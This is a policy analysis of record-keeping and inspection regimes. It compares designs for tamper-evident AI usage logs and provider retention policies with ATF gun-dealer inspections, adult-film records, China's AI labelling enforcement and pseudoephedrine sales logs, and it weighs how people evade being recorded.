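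In a toy version with three-digit codes, each entry's code is the last three digits of the sum of the time, the account number, the model number and seven times the previous entry's code. The time 09:14 is treated as 914. Entry 1 has no previous entry, so it uses a fixed value, here 100, in place of the previous code.

| Entry | Time | Account | Model | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
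| 1 | 09:14 | 52 | 3 | 100 | 669 |
| 2 | 09:20 | 87 | 3 | 669 | 693 |
| 3 | 09:31 | 52 | 4 | 693 | 838 |

Suppose an employee wants to hide a request from account 87 and changes the account number in entry 2 to 52. An auditor who repeats the sum gets 658 instead of 693. If the employee also replaces 693 with 658, entry 2 looks right, but entry 3 still lists 693 as the previous code. Correcting that changes entry 3's code from 838 to 593, so the employee has to rewrite every later entry too.

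With the toy sum, it is easy to find a false entry that produces the same code as a real one. For example, a request at 09:21 from account 86 would produce the same code as the real entry 2. Ojewale and colleagues' program uses SHA-256, a standard hash function for which finding such a match is infeasible, as far as cryptographers know.

However, an employee who controls the whole log can alter an entry and have a program rewrite all the later ones, so the chain still looks intact. Giving the latest code to an outsider makes such edits detectable. If a regulator had received the code 838 that evening, a log ending in 593 would expose the edit. Ojewale and colleagues suggest depositing codes with an outside timestamping service and having each company sign its entries.

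The log needs the same precaution against someone cutting off its end. If someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still fit together. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can detect truncation by replaying the chain, but that is true only if the auditor has a later code, or a count of the entries, from somewhere else.

Even an intact chain can't prove that an entry was true when the company made it. If two colleagues share account 52, the chain will preserve the wrong impression of who was typing. It also can't prove that the log is complete. If the software never recorded a request, the chain shows no gap, because the next entry links to the last recorded one. Kainan and Hershman make the same two points about digital signatures.

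The nearest equivalent to a gun inspector's stock count may be to compare a business customer's log with its AI provider's records. If a bank logged 10,000 requests on Tuesday and the provider billed it for 10,400, someone has to explain the other 400. This check isn't possible when one company runs the whole service, as with most consumer chatbots.

### Four designs

A legislator could combine these parts in many ways, but the main choice is how much content the company must keep. Four designs cover most of the range.

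Design A logs only events, and perhaps the settings and the length of each answer. The draft standards for the EU's AI Act point roughly toward this design.

Design B adds a hash of each output. The company cannot recover the output from the hash, but given a file, it can compute the file's hash and look for a match in the log. This works only with an exact copy, which limits its use in tracing. Hashes also conceal short answers badly, since anyone can compute the hash of "yes" and search for it. Mixing a secret value into each hash would prevent that if the company protected the secret.

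Design C is an event log plus the content of exchanges that software flags as suspicious, so the content of any exchange the software fails to flag is lost. Microsoft and Google Cloud both do something like this for many of the models they host. When Microsoft's software detects signs of abuse, for example, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review.

Design D keeps all prompts and outputs for a fixed period, alongside the event log. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes such a policy for the company's most capable models, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes one for businesses that connect directly to its Gemini models.

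Any of the four designs could include preservation on request. An official who suspects a particular account would ask the company to stop deleting that account's records while the official seeks authority to read them. The request can only preserve records that still exist. If a company deletes a conversation's content after 30 days, a request on day 31 is too late to save it, and under design A there would be no content to preserve. When the New York Times sought users' data in its lawsuit, OpenAI said it removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. A preservation order relies on that kind of exception.

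### What companies already keep

The main providers' retention periods range from 72 hours to several years, and deleting a chat may not remove all of it. In ChatGPT, files the user saved separately remain after the chat is deleted, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep a flagged conversation for two years and its automated safety scores for seven. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, chats that human reviewers have seen can remain for up to three years after the user deletes them, disconnected from the user's account.

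| Service | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats: up to 2 years; de-identified chats used for training, with permission: up to 5 years |
| Gemini apps | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Activity saving off: 72 hours; reviewed chats: up to 3 years |
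| OpenAI models, direct business access | Up to 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs | Approved customers can have their content left out |
| Claude Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | Some business customers temporarily exempt |
| Gemini models, direct business access | 55 days | |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Flagged prompts only, up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement exempt by default |
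| Google Cloud, other developers' "Advanced AI" models | Up to 30 days | Some approved projects exempt |

Retention periods can differ by feature even within one company. OpenAI's service for businesses keeps no abuse-monitoring log for audio transcription, keeps one for up to 30 days for most text requests, and stores conversation objects until the customer deletes them.

Anthropic changed its retention policy for its strongest models twice in 2026. Some business customers had a zero-retention arrangement, which meant that Anthropic did not keep their prompts and outputs. From 9 June it required 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for these customers. Anthropic argued that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. By November, the list in Anthropic's *Covered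 Models* had grown to six models.

Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers found the requirement hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise, which the company began introducing in autumn 2026. A customer can keep the log in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for signs of misuse. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the conversations. In the meantime, eligible customers have zero retention again.

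OpenAI announced a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The company would receive only the category and severity of each warning, though it still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse. The two rivals agree that checking each request separately misses some serious misuse, which makes the claim more credible. Their systems also show that a company can search for patterns without giving employees access to the content.

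These arrangements move a government's best evidence from OpenAI to the customer. An official who asked OpenAI about a customer on this system might learn that software had raised a severe warning, but would have to go to the customer for the conversation, even if the customer were the suspect.

Most of the business retention periods are much shorter than the six months in the EU and Chinese rules, but neither rule covers most of these conversations. A provider of a high-risk system could probably keep an event log for six months and still delete most conversations after 30 days.

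### How much storage the designs need

According to TechRound, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025. The number is probably higher now. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had passed a billion active users, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use the chatbot more often over time. A cautious assumption is 3 billion exchanges a day.

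If each exchange takes up 5 kilobytes, enough for about 800 words of plain text, the total is 15 terabytes a day. Over six months (183 days), that is about 2,700 terabytes, or 2.7 petabytes. The table's other inputs are illustrative: a 500-byte event entry per exchange, one exchange in 100 flagged by software, 100 million images a day at 1.5 megabytes each, 10 million short videos a day at 20 megabytes each, and storage at $20 per terabyte per month.

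| What the company keeps | Added per day | Total after six months | Storage bill per month at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A: events | 1.5 TB | 275 TB | $5,500 |
| Design B: events and a 32-byte hash | 1.6 TB | 292 TB | $5,800 |
| Design C: events and flagged text | 1.65 TB | 302 TB | $6,000 |
| Design D: events and all text | 16.5 TB | 3.0 PB | $60,000 |
| All images, in addition | 150 TB | 27 PB | $550,000 |
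| All videos, in addition | 200 TB | 37 PB | $730,000 |

For text, the cost of storage is a weak argument against any of the designs. Even design D would cost the operator of the world's most popular chatbot about $720,000 a year, which might pay for a few engineers. Images and video cost far more to store, so a law could reasonably treat them differently, for instance by requiring design B for video and design D only for text.

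The assumption of 5 kilobytes per exchange is the most likely to be wrong, because agents can use far more. A model usually rereads the whole history of a task at each step. If an agent takes 50 steps and rereads an average of 200 kilobytes at each, a log that saves the full input every time will grow by 10 megabytes, as much as 2,000 ordinary exchanges. If one exchange in 100 were a task of that size, agents alone would add 300 terabytes a day. Saving only the new material at each step would avoid most of the repetition, but the company would then need software to reconstruct the model's full input at a given step.

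### The costs beyond storage

A log is of little use unless people can search it. Searching billions of conversations by name, phrase or file requires an index, which takes additional storage and computing power to build and update. Cloud companies may charge for reading and moving data as well as storing it, and Anthropic's customers who keep their own logs will pay any such charges. OpenAI lets corporate customers retrieve their employees' ChatGPT conversations and lists 13 integrations built by companies that specialise in legal searches and preventing data leaks, which suggests that businesses find searching hard enough to buy help with it.

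Security and staff would probably cost more than storage. A store of everyone's prompts would attract thieves and curious employees. At Microsoft, reviewers look up individual requests by number from specially secured computers, after a manager has approved temporary access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must also work there. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, and the reviewer cannot alter that log. A large provider can spread these costs over millions of users, but a ten-person company with an image generator would also need one person to review the material and another to approve access.

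The provider's customers have paperwork too. Anthropic reports that a business that lets another company hold sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts.

Deletion requests are awkward under designs C and D. When a user asks a company to erase a conversation, the text may also be in a search index, a backup, a reviewer's file and the hash chain. If each chained entry contains the conversation itself, erasing it breaks the chain, and an auditor cannot tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

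A better arrangement keeps the content in a separate store and puts only its hash in the chain. Kainan and Hershman's signed records work roughly this way and survive when someone deletes the logs they refer to. An auditor could then see that a conversation took place and that the text is gone, but not whether the user asked for the deletion or the company did it for its own convenience. To show which, the company would also have to log each deletion with its date, reason and approver.

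## Inspections, penalties and compliance

A deletion log is of little use unless someone outside the company eventually looks at it. Official inspectors do this for most of the older records. The fullest figures are for gun dealers, because ATF publishes its inspection results every year.

### Inside a gun shop

ATF investigators generally arrive without notice during business hours, after running background checks on the people who control the business. According to ATF's *Firearms Compliance Inspections*, a dealer who refuses entry commits a wilful violation, and ATF will try to revoke the licence.

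An inspection consists mostly of two comparisons. The investigator matches the guns on the premises with the entries in the dealer's book that show no sale, then checks the recorded sales against the Forms 4473. A missing form may mean that the shop misfiled it or that it sold a gun without checking the buyer.

Inspections can recover a lot of missing information. In 2007, ATF reported, investigators found nearly 130,000 guns that dealers could neither locate nor show as sold. After investigators worked through the records with the dealers, about 31,000 remained unaccounted for. Most of the missing guns presumably reflected record-keeping errors, but if police recovered one of the 31,000, they could not use the dealer's records to trace a buyer.

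An inspection takes days, or a week or more at a large shop. At the end, the investigator goes through any violations with the dealer, notes the dealer's explanations and reviews the federal rules. The mildest outcome is a written report of violations, followed in severity by a warning letter and then a warning conference, which is a compulsory meeting with ATF managers. ATF can revoke a licence only for a wilful violation, and the dealer can ask for a hearing and then go to court. Some dealers keep their licences by agreeing to a temporary closure or an independent audit. Federal law generally allows only one inspection in any 12 months.

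### One dealer in nine

The table compares ATF's results for the 2025 fiscal year with those in ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). These results are the outcomes ATF staff recommended, and a few may have changed on appeal.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 9,696 | 8,472 |
| No violations | 5,207 | 4,604 |
| Report of violations | 1,689 | 1,553 |
| Warning letter | 721 | 677 |
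| Warning conference | 214 | 547 |
| Licence surrendered or business closed | 1,488 | 881 |
| Revocation | 195 | 83 |
| Other | 182 | 127 |

More than half of the inspections in each year found nothing wrong. The share ending in revocation fell from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, while warning conferences more than doubled, so some dealers who would have lost their licences in 2024 may have been called to a warning conference instead in 2025.

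ATF counted 127,739 licences in 2025, but 49,984 belonged to collectors, whom it seldom inspects. It carried out 8,472 inspections, so the average chance of an inspection for the remaining 77,755 businesses was 10.9 per cent, or about one in nine, down from about one in eight in 2024. If ATF chose businesses at random at the 2025 rate, just under a third would go ten years without a visit. It focuses on shops it considers risky, so other shops have a lower chance of inspection. The number of investigators also fell from 857 to 722, and they have to vet new applicants and inspect explosives businesses too.

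ATF's stated goal was to inspect every dealer once every three years, but it has long missed that goal, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Risk-Based Inspection* (2023). In February 2022, 2,275 active licensees had last been inspected more than ten years earlier. In a sample of field offices' plans, ATF had not completed 56 per cent of its planned recall inspections, the follow-up visits to dealers with serious violations. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, since the sample ran from 2018 to 2020.

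ATF seems to be reasonably good at choosing which dealers to inspect. Each year its field divisions draw up a list of about 100 high-risk dealers. Inspectors found violations in 76 per cent of inspections of those dealers, compared with 33 per cent of all inspections. But ATF had never tested its risk indicators, and it missed 9 per cent of the visits on the list.

The auditors did not assess how thorough the inspections were. In 2004 the same office found that inspection quality was inconsistent, and in 2013 it noted that ATF had standardised its procedures. It is therefore unclear how many errors a typical inspection misses, and how many of the 4,604 clean results in 2025 were correct.

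The auditors were most critical of the penalties. One dealer that failed to complete background checks four times received a warning letter, and another that failed nine times received a warning conference, but ATF recommended revocation for a third that failed once. Inspectors cited 214 licensees in two or more inspections for supplying guns to people barred from having them, and ATF recommended revocation for only 15 of these licensees. The data did not show which violations ATF had judged wilful, so the auditors could not say that every lenient decision was wrong. They warned that dealers might think ATF tolerated certain violations or punished them unpredictably.

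### Strict and lenient years

ATF had already adopted a stricter policy by the time the audit appeared. In May 2021 The Trace, a news organisation that covers gun violence, and USA Today reported that ATF managers often reduced recommended revocations to warnings. The following month the White House announced a "zero-tolerance" policy, under which ATF was to seek revocation for five kinds of wilful violation: selling to a prohibited person, skipping a background check, falsifying records, ignoring a trace request and refusing an inspection. Revocations rose from 27 in 2021 to 90 in 2022, 170 in 2023 and 195 in 2024, according to ATF's *Defining “Willfully” for Firearms Violations* (2026).

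The Trace (2024) examined the inspection records behind 91 revocations of gun dealers' licences from 2021 and 2022. Most involved serious misconduct, such as taking part in trafficking or repeatedly selling to prohibited buyers, although industry groups complained that dealers were losing their livelihoods over clerical errors. In about a fifth of the 91 cases, supervisors had overruled an inspector who recommended only a warning. A shop in Cheyenne, Wyoming, lost its licence at its first inspection over a missing background-check document. The owner said he later found the document in the records ATF returned to him, but investigators would not reverse the decision. Enforcement also varied by region. In 2024 the Houston division revoked 0.4 per cent of the licences it inspected, while the Washington, D.C., division revoked more than 13 per cent.

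ATF (2025) replaced the policy in May 2025 with one that has no presumption of revocation and under which investigators weigh intent, past compliance and the risk to the public. A year later, it proposed adding a narrower definition of "willfully" to its regulations. Under the proposal, a dealer would have to intend the forbidden conduct and either know that it was unlawful or have deliberately avoided knowledge of the law. Owners would be responsible for an employee's violation only if they knew of it and then concealed it, left it uncorrected or failed to take suitable action against the employee.

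ATF argues that Congress added "willfully" to the criminal and licensing provisions at the same time, in 1986, and must have meant the same thing in both. The Supreme Court has read the criminal provision to require knowledge that the conduct was unlawful. ATF also says that, under the old approach, investigators explained the rules to dealers and then treated later mistakes as willful because the dealers had been told.

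Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on Licensee Violations of the Gun Control Act* (2026) defends the appeals courts' reading, under which "plain indifference" to a known duty is enough. Everytown argues that Congress wanted to spare dealers who make honest mistakes, not those who ignore the rules altogether. Everytown has the stronger position on the case law, since ATF acknowledges that at least nine federal circuits disagree with it. ATF also concedes that some of the roughly 152 dealers a year who lost their licences under the strict policy might go on breaking the rules, though it calls the risk to the public slim and speculative.

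Lickenbrock (2026), writing for an Everytown news site in *ATF Leaders Pander to Gun Rights Groups at 2026 Conference*, argues that ATF's leaders have stopped caring about enforcement against the industry. The table supports the weaker claim that ATF still inspected thousands of businesses in 2025 but was much less likely to close one.

Dealers' records may have improved modestly under the tougher policy. The share of inspections with no violations was 49 per cent between October 2010 and February 2022, and 54 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. However, ATF also changed how it selected dealers, and the share did not fall when revocations did.

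### Mistakes, lies and harm

The most common violation in 2025 was a faulty acquisition and disposition entry. ATF recorded 40,763 of these, up from 37,654 the year before, although it carried out an eighth fewer inspections. Every error counts separately, so one large shop with a careless clerk can add hundreds, and the rise does not mean that gun dealing became more dangerous. Of the three dealers in the Inspector General's comparison, the one that ATF wanted to close had 475 violations, while the other two had 625 and 1,282.

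Counting dealers instead of errors helps but can also mislead. The Smoking Gun's *ATF Found Violations in One in Five Gun Dealer Inspections* counted only the inspections that ended in a report of violations, not those that ended in a warning or a revocation. With those included, about a third of the 2025 inspections found a violation.

Inspectors cite dealers for deliberate falsification much less often than for sloppiness. Between October 2010 and February 2022, they cited 987 licensees for falsifying records and 5,968 for failing to run a required background check. ATF recommended revocation for about a fifth of the falsifiers, a far higher share than for dealers who skipped checks. But an inspector is more likely to notice a blank box than a false statement. If a buyer lies on Form 4473 and the dealer copies the lie into the book, both of the inspector's comparisons will match.

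The number of violations reflects how accurately dealers fill in their paperwork and how hard ATF looked, but it does not measure harm. A dealer could be missing a thousand signatures without any gun reaching the wrong hands, and a dealer with perfect records could knowingly sell to someone buying for a trafficker. One ATF official told the auditors that a shop linked to many crime guns does not necessarily break any rules. Judging whether the paperwork prevents crime requires other evidence.

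### The adult-film records nobody inspects

Section 2257 carries harsher penalties than gun dealers usually face for paperwork violations, but the government has barely checked compliance with it. Smith recounted that the FBI made 29 inspections from 2006 until it shut the programme down in early 2008, and that the government had no plans to resume. The Free Speech Coalition, the industry's trade association, alone represented more than 1,000 businesses and individuals. The 2015 ruling that inspectors need a warrant made a revival harder, but the programme had already been dormant for seven years.

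Although the regulations forbid advance notice of inspections, agents gave it on several occasions, and the court found no sign that it had spoiled a search. The agents thought it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to fabricate the required records within 24 hours. A forger would need an identity document with a face that matched the film, and would have to make the aliases and titles agree across the whole index. Some of the 29 inspections took agents into kitchens, dining rooms and garages. A day's notice would spare producers the sudden arrival of agents in their homes and do little to hinder enforcement.

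With no one checking, producers could have anything from perfect files to a printed label with no files behind it. Some clearly complied, as Dodson and Ross did when they began asking contributors for identification. Producers have reasons to comply, including a possible prison sentence if they don't and the usefulness of a record that a performer showed an adult's identity card if someone later questions her age. Publishers who rely on the original producer's copies also have a reason to ask for them. But nobody can give a compliance rate for Section 2257 comparable to ATF's 54 per cent.

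Payment companies have since filled part of the gap. In 2021 Mastercard began requiring banks that process payments for adult sites to make sure the sites document the age and identity of everyone shown and everyone who uploads material. The requirement covers sites that only host users' videos, which Section 2257 largely does not. A card network can also act without a warrant or criminal trial, and a site that loses card payments may lose much of its income within days. But banks' checks on sites are private, so outsiders have nothing like ATF's annual table for judging whether the checks are careful, fair or frequent.

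### Labels and logs in China

China offers an early example of enforcing rules on AI-generated content. In February 2026 Yu Yonghe, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, wrote that leading AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items in the four months since its labelling rules took effect. His article is translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu did not say how many items should have been labelled but were not.

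A campaign by China's internet regulator began in April, and its first phase removed more than 14,000 AI products, according to *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), a German-language summary on a Chinese state portal. That phase targeted faulty labelling, unregistered models, weak content filters and other failings. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported another 5.61 million deleted items and action against 49,000 accounts by September, in a second phase aimed at false information, impersonation and harm to minors. Like ATF's violation counts, these totals combine many offences, and they rise when officials work harder as well as when companies behave worse.

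*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that many clearly AI-generated videos on WeChat and the social network Rednote were still unlabelled in early June, after the campaign had started. Screenshots and format conversions can strip out the hidden label, and detection software is a poor substitute. Commercial detectors that scored 91 per cent on wholly AI-made images scored 55 per cent when AI had altered only part of a real image. They also wrongly flag human work, and some artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove they made their art.

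Some firms sell AI output without visible labels, which Article 9 permits if they keep the required logs. ByteDance's image and video generator Dreamina, known in China as Jimeng AI, watermarks free users' output and sells watermark-free output to subscribers. Another ByteDance service, Dramart, also offers unmarked files but explains the legal requirements to its users. ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 omits the watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that regulators penalised Jimeng AI for labelling violations.

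None of the published totals, however, includes inspections of the logs behind those clean files. Regulators probably concentrate on labels because labels are easier to check than logs. An official can download an app, generate a picture and see whether it has a label, but has to go to the company to find out whether it recorded the request.

Private enforcement is also uneven in China. Rednote dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI. Qian judged that this went beyond what the state required, and attributed it to Rednote's business, which depends on users feeling they are talking to other people. A platform that earns its money from traffic has less reason to remove popular synthetic videos.

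### Who would inspect an AI usage log

EU authorities will need a reason to ask for a provider's logs, so the process will be more like tracing a gun than inspecting a gun shop. A missing log might therefore be discovered only after something had gone wrong. Routine visits would require many inspectors. ATF has 722 investigators for about 78,000 businesses and reaches one in nine each year. There could be far more organisations using AI to screen job applicants or assess borrowers.

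Companies that control access to the market could do some of the checking. In China, app stores must verify an AI service's labelling materials before listing it, and a cloud host could ask for evidence that a customer's system keeps logs. Like the card networks, hosts can act quickly. But hosts such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell AI services, and a small provider might not want a competitor deciding whether its records were good enough.

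Software could do much of an inspector's routine work. It could read every log entry every night, whereas an ATF investigator may need a week to inspect one large shop.

| Question | Could software check it? |
|---|---|
| Does every entry have the required fields? | Yes |
| Did the company keep entries for the full period? | Yes |
| Has anyone changed or removed an entry? | Yes, if an outsider holds earlier codes from the hash chain |
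| Did the company log every request? | Partly, with test requests or another company's records |
| Does the account belong to the person named? | No |
| Did the company choose the right events to log? | No, a person has to judge |

Test requests would help most with consumer chatbots, where no business customer holds a second set of records. An inspector would open ordinary accounts, send some requests, and later ask the company for the matching entries. In China, inspectors could test Article 9 the same way, by buying an image without a watermark and then asking for the log. If a company fails to record a random 1 per cent of its requests, 300 test requests have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one gap (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The method would not catch a company that deleted only one embarrassing customer's records, or one that recognised the inspector's accounts.

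Advance notice of an inspection is riskier with AI logs than with performers' files. Software can rewrite a million log entries overnight, and an inspector can't check them the way they can compare the face on a performer's identity card with the film. A day's notice would do little harm, however, if the company regularly deposited hashes from its hash chain with an outside party.

Error counts would be even less informative for AI usage logs than they are for gun dealers. If a faulty clock put the wrong time on every entry for a service that handles 3 million requests a day, ATF's method of counting would produce 3 million violations in a day. A 2024 bill in Congress, the RIFLE Act, would have made ATF treat multiple record-keeping errors as a single violation. That could excuse a great deal of carelessness by gun dealers, but for automated logs it makes more sense to count faults and record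 how long each lasted and how many people it affected.

The pattern of missing entries may help distinguish accidents from deception. An outage usually leaves a gap across all accounts, whereas a gap confined to one account during the week of a complaint would deserve a closer look. Many cases will fall in between. If a company's monitoring software warns for five months that the log is dropping entries, and managers are too busy to fix it, nobody has falsified anything. Under the appeals courts' reading of "willfully", the company could still lose a licence, if it needed one. Under ATF's proposed definition, it could argue that it never meant to break the law. A logging law with that standard would give managers little reason to act on the warnings.

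## How people avoid being recorded

A company can log every request accurately and still have a poor record of the people officials most want to find, because those people have the strongest reason to avoid being recorded. They can do this in three broad ways. They can create a false entry, for example by showing a forged identity card. They can put the entry in someone else's name by having a friend, for instance, make the purchase. Or they can get the same thing from somebody who keeps no record.

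These three ways of avoiding a record cause different problems for an investigator. A false entry names a person who does not exist, and stricter identity checks can prevent some of these entries. An entry in someone else's name leads to a real person, who may agree to talk, but identity checks rarely catch it because the documents are genuine. Someone who leaves the channel produces no entry at all, so a log can look cleaner while becoming less useful.

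### Cold medicine and the return of the labs

People have avoided the pseudoephedrine log in all three ways. In 2004 US police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine lab incidents, a count that includes dump sites and discarded equipment as well as working labs. Most domestic labs were small and relied on medicine from ordinary shops. That year Oklahoma became the first state to make pharmacists keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter, check identification and log each sale. More than 30 other states had passed laws on retail sales by November 2005, and the federal log and purchase limits followed in 2006. By 2007 reported incidents had fallen to about 7,000. The officers and officials GAO interviewed credited the restrictions with most of the drop.

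The count rose again, passing 15,000 in 2010, and people GAO interviewed gave two main reasons. A new small-batch method needed less pseudoephedrine, so users could make their own supply. Smurfing, in which cooks recruit people to buy for them at several shops, also spread. A box that cost $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100, which was enough to attract students, homeless people and pensioners. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) add in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production* that Mexico restricted imports of the ingredients in 2008 and 2009, which may have pushed some production back into the United States.

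The national total for 2011, 13,530, is probably too low, because police had to report an incident only if the DEA paid for the clean-up. The DEA's money ran out between February and September that year.

Some smurfs also used false names. In 2012 a traffic stop in Tennessee led officers to a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identity cards over nine months to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. The tracking system had blocked one of their purchases. Eight people buying the federal maximum under their own names could have bought 648 grams in that time, so the cards may have done more to hide the buyers than to increase the amount they bought.

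### What electronic tracking changed

NPLEx adds up each person's purchases across shops and alerts the pharmacist to an over-limit sale. It was meant to catch people who split their purchases between shops, which separate paper logs missed. In 2011 it blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states, while 15.5 million went through. But someone who buys for a meth cook and stays within the limit never triggers an alert. GAO found that meth lab incidents in the three states that had used electronic tracking longest had risen again to their highest level since the sales restrictions began.

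| State | Electronic tracking began | Incidents in 2004 | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

Tennessee used its own tracking system before it adopted NPLEx in January 2012. *2014 Follow-up Report* (Mattson, 2014), written for the state comptroller, lists 2,082 lab incidents in 2010, 1,687 in 2011 and 1,811 in 2012. The missing clean-up money affected the 2011 figure, so there is no clear trend. Police reported 1,485 incidents in the first ten months of 2013, almost the same as in that period of 2012.

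NPLEx blocked only 2 or 3 per cent of attempted purchases in Tennessee. In other states that tracked sales, incidents fell by 58 per cent in Alabama and rose by 72 per cent in Illinois between 2010 and 2012. Mattson concluded that comparing states could not show which policy worked.

The Consumer Healthcare Products Association, whose members make the medicines and pay for NPLEx, argued instead that smurfing could not be common, because the number of individual buyers in Tennessee had fallen by 5 per cent in a year. That is weak evidence, since a mild cold season could have the same effect. Mattson's figures also suggest that smurfs would be hard to spot. Of about 460,000 buyers in the first half of 2013, 80 per cent bought less than five grams, and anyone who bought a box or two for a cook would be among them.

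Some officers thought blocking sales had made their work harder. Indiana and Tennessee had previously used systems that recorded an over-limit sale but let it go ahead. The buyer had then committed an offence, which gave officers a suspect and could support a search warrant. Once NPLEx stopped the sale at the counter, officers no longer had that offence to act on, and they told GAO that investigations took longer. Tennessee's drug task force flagged 18 per cent fewer suspicious purchases in 2013 and said NPLEx had made them harder to identify. The fall could mean less smurfing, better-hidden smurfing or both.

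The log was more useful for following known suspects than for finding unknown ones. NPLEx still alerts officers when a person they have named buys or tries to buy the medicine. One Tennessee task force put a watch on someone it already suspected, received an email about a purchase, and found that the person had sold the medicine to a cook in Mississippi.

AI providers face a similar choice when a request breaks their rules. If the system refuses, the user learns roughly where the limit is, and a refused request may not be a crime. But answering a dangerous request to collect evidence would be hard to defend. It is probably better to refuse and record the refusal.

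### Requiring a prescription

Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, Oregon from July 2006 and Mississippi from July 2010. Mississippi had about 321 lab incidents in 2011, 66 per cent below its peak. But incidents also fell by more than half in Arkansas and Louisiana, which had no such statewide law, and by 94 per cent in Washington, which borders Oregon, between 2005 and 2011.

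GAO built a statistical model for Oregon that adjusted for factors such as policing and distance from Mexico. It estimated that the rate of lab incidents fell by more than 90 per cent after the law. Two studies from 2012 found no significant effect, which GAO attributed to differences in method and data. Oregon's law came within months of the federal limits, so it would be hard to separate their effects with any model.

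Mississippi provides a better test, because its law came four years after the federal one. Cunningham and colleagues built a comparison state from a weighted blend of other places, mainly Tennessee, Washington DC, Missouri and Kentucky, whose lab seizures had followed a similar trend to Mississippi's before the law. Over the next two years police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi, 77 per cent fewer than the 3,403 predicted by the blend. The same method found no gap as large in the other states. However, the price of methamphetamine did not detectably change, so users could apparently still get it, though the price data are noisy enough to hide a small rise.

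Some buyers crossed the state line. NPLEx recorded more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states by people with Mississippi identity cards. Many of these buyers may have had colds, but local officers believed much of the medicine went to meth labs. Arkansas and Alabama have since restricted sales to such visitors.

Oregon and Mississippi record pseudoephedrine prescriptions in their monitoring databases, but the main change was that a doctor had to approve the purchase. Officers in both states told GAO they knew of no meth lab that had obtained its pseudoephedrine through a forged or improper prescription. The requirement also affected other customers. Recorded sales in Mississippi, excluding Walmart's, dropped from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, and many of the people who stopped buying presumably wanted the medicine only for congestion.

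### Where the drug comes from now

Domestic meth labs have nearly disappeared, but the log may not be the reason. DEA (2024) counted 60 lab seizures in 2023, down from more than 23,000 in 2004. In *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas 2023 Efforts to Stop Methamphetamine Trafficking*, the White House drug office (ONDCP) reported that its regional task forces seized 5,000 labs in 2012 and 34 in 2023.

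But the drug did not disappear. Nearly all the methamphetamine sold in the United States now comes from Mexico. According to the DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment*, more than 98 per cent of the seized samples it analysed were made by the P2P method, which does not need pseudoephedrine. The drug averaged about 95 per cent purity, and American producers could not match the quantity or quality. Deaths involving the class of stimulants that is mostly methamphetamine rose every year from 2011 to 2023, when they reached 36,251, but have since fallen.

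Mexican producers supplied most of the market long before the labs closed. GAO cited a DEA estimate that they supplied about 80 per cent of the illicit methamphetamine used in the United States, and *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation among people injecting* dates the P2P method's dominance to 2010. The log therefore covered a minority of the supply even while the small labs were spreading.

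*Meth lab busts down in TN, but meth use is high* (Barrett, 2014) reported that meth lab seizures in Tennessee fell 40.8 per cent over a year. The head of the state's task force attributed the fall to more enforcement, a surge in Mexican supply, and lower pseudoephedrine sales after a new purchase limit. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee sees drop in meth lab seizures* reported that about as many people appeared to be using meth as before.

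Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, reached a similar conclusion about the early state laws. They used the different dates on which states restricted sales to estimate that the rules cut the number of labs by 36 per cent, but they found no change in methamphetamine consumption. Some producers bought ingredients in states without such laws, but labs did not systematically move to those states, so production had probably moved abroad.

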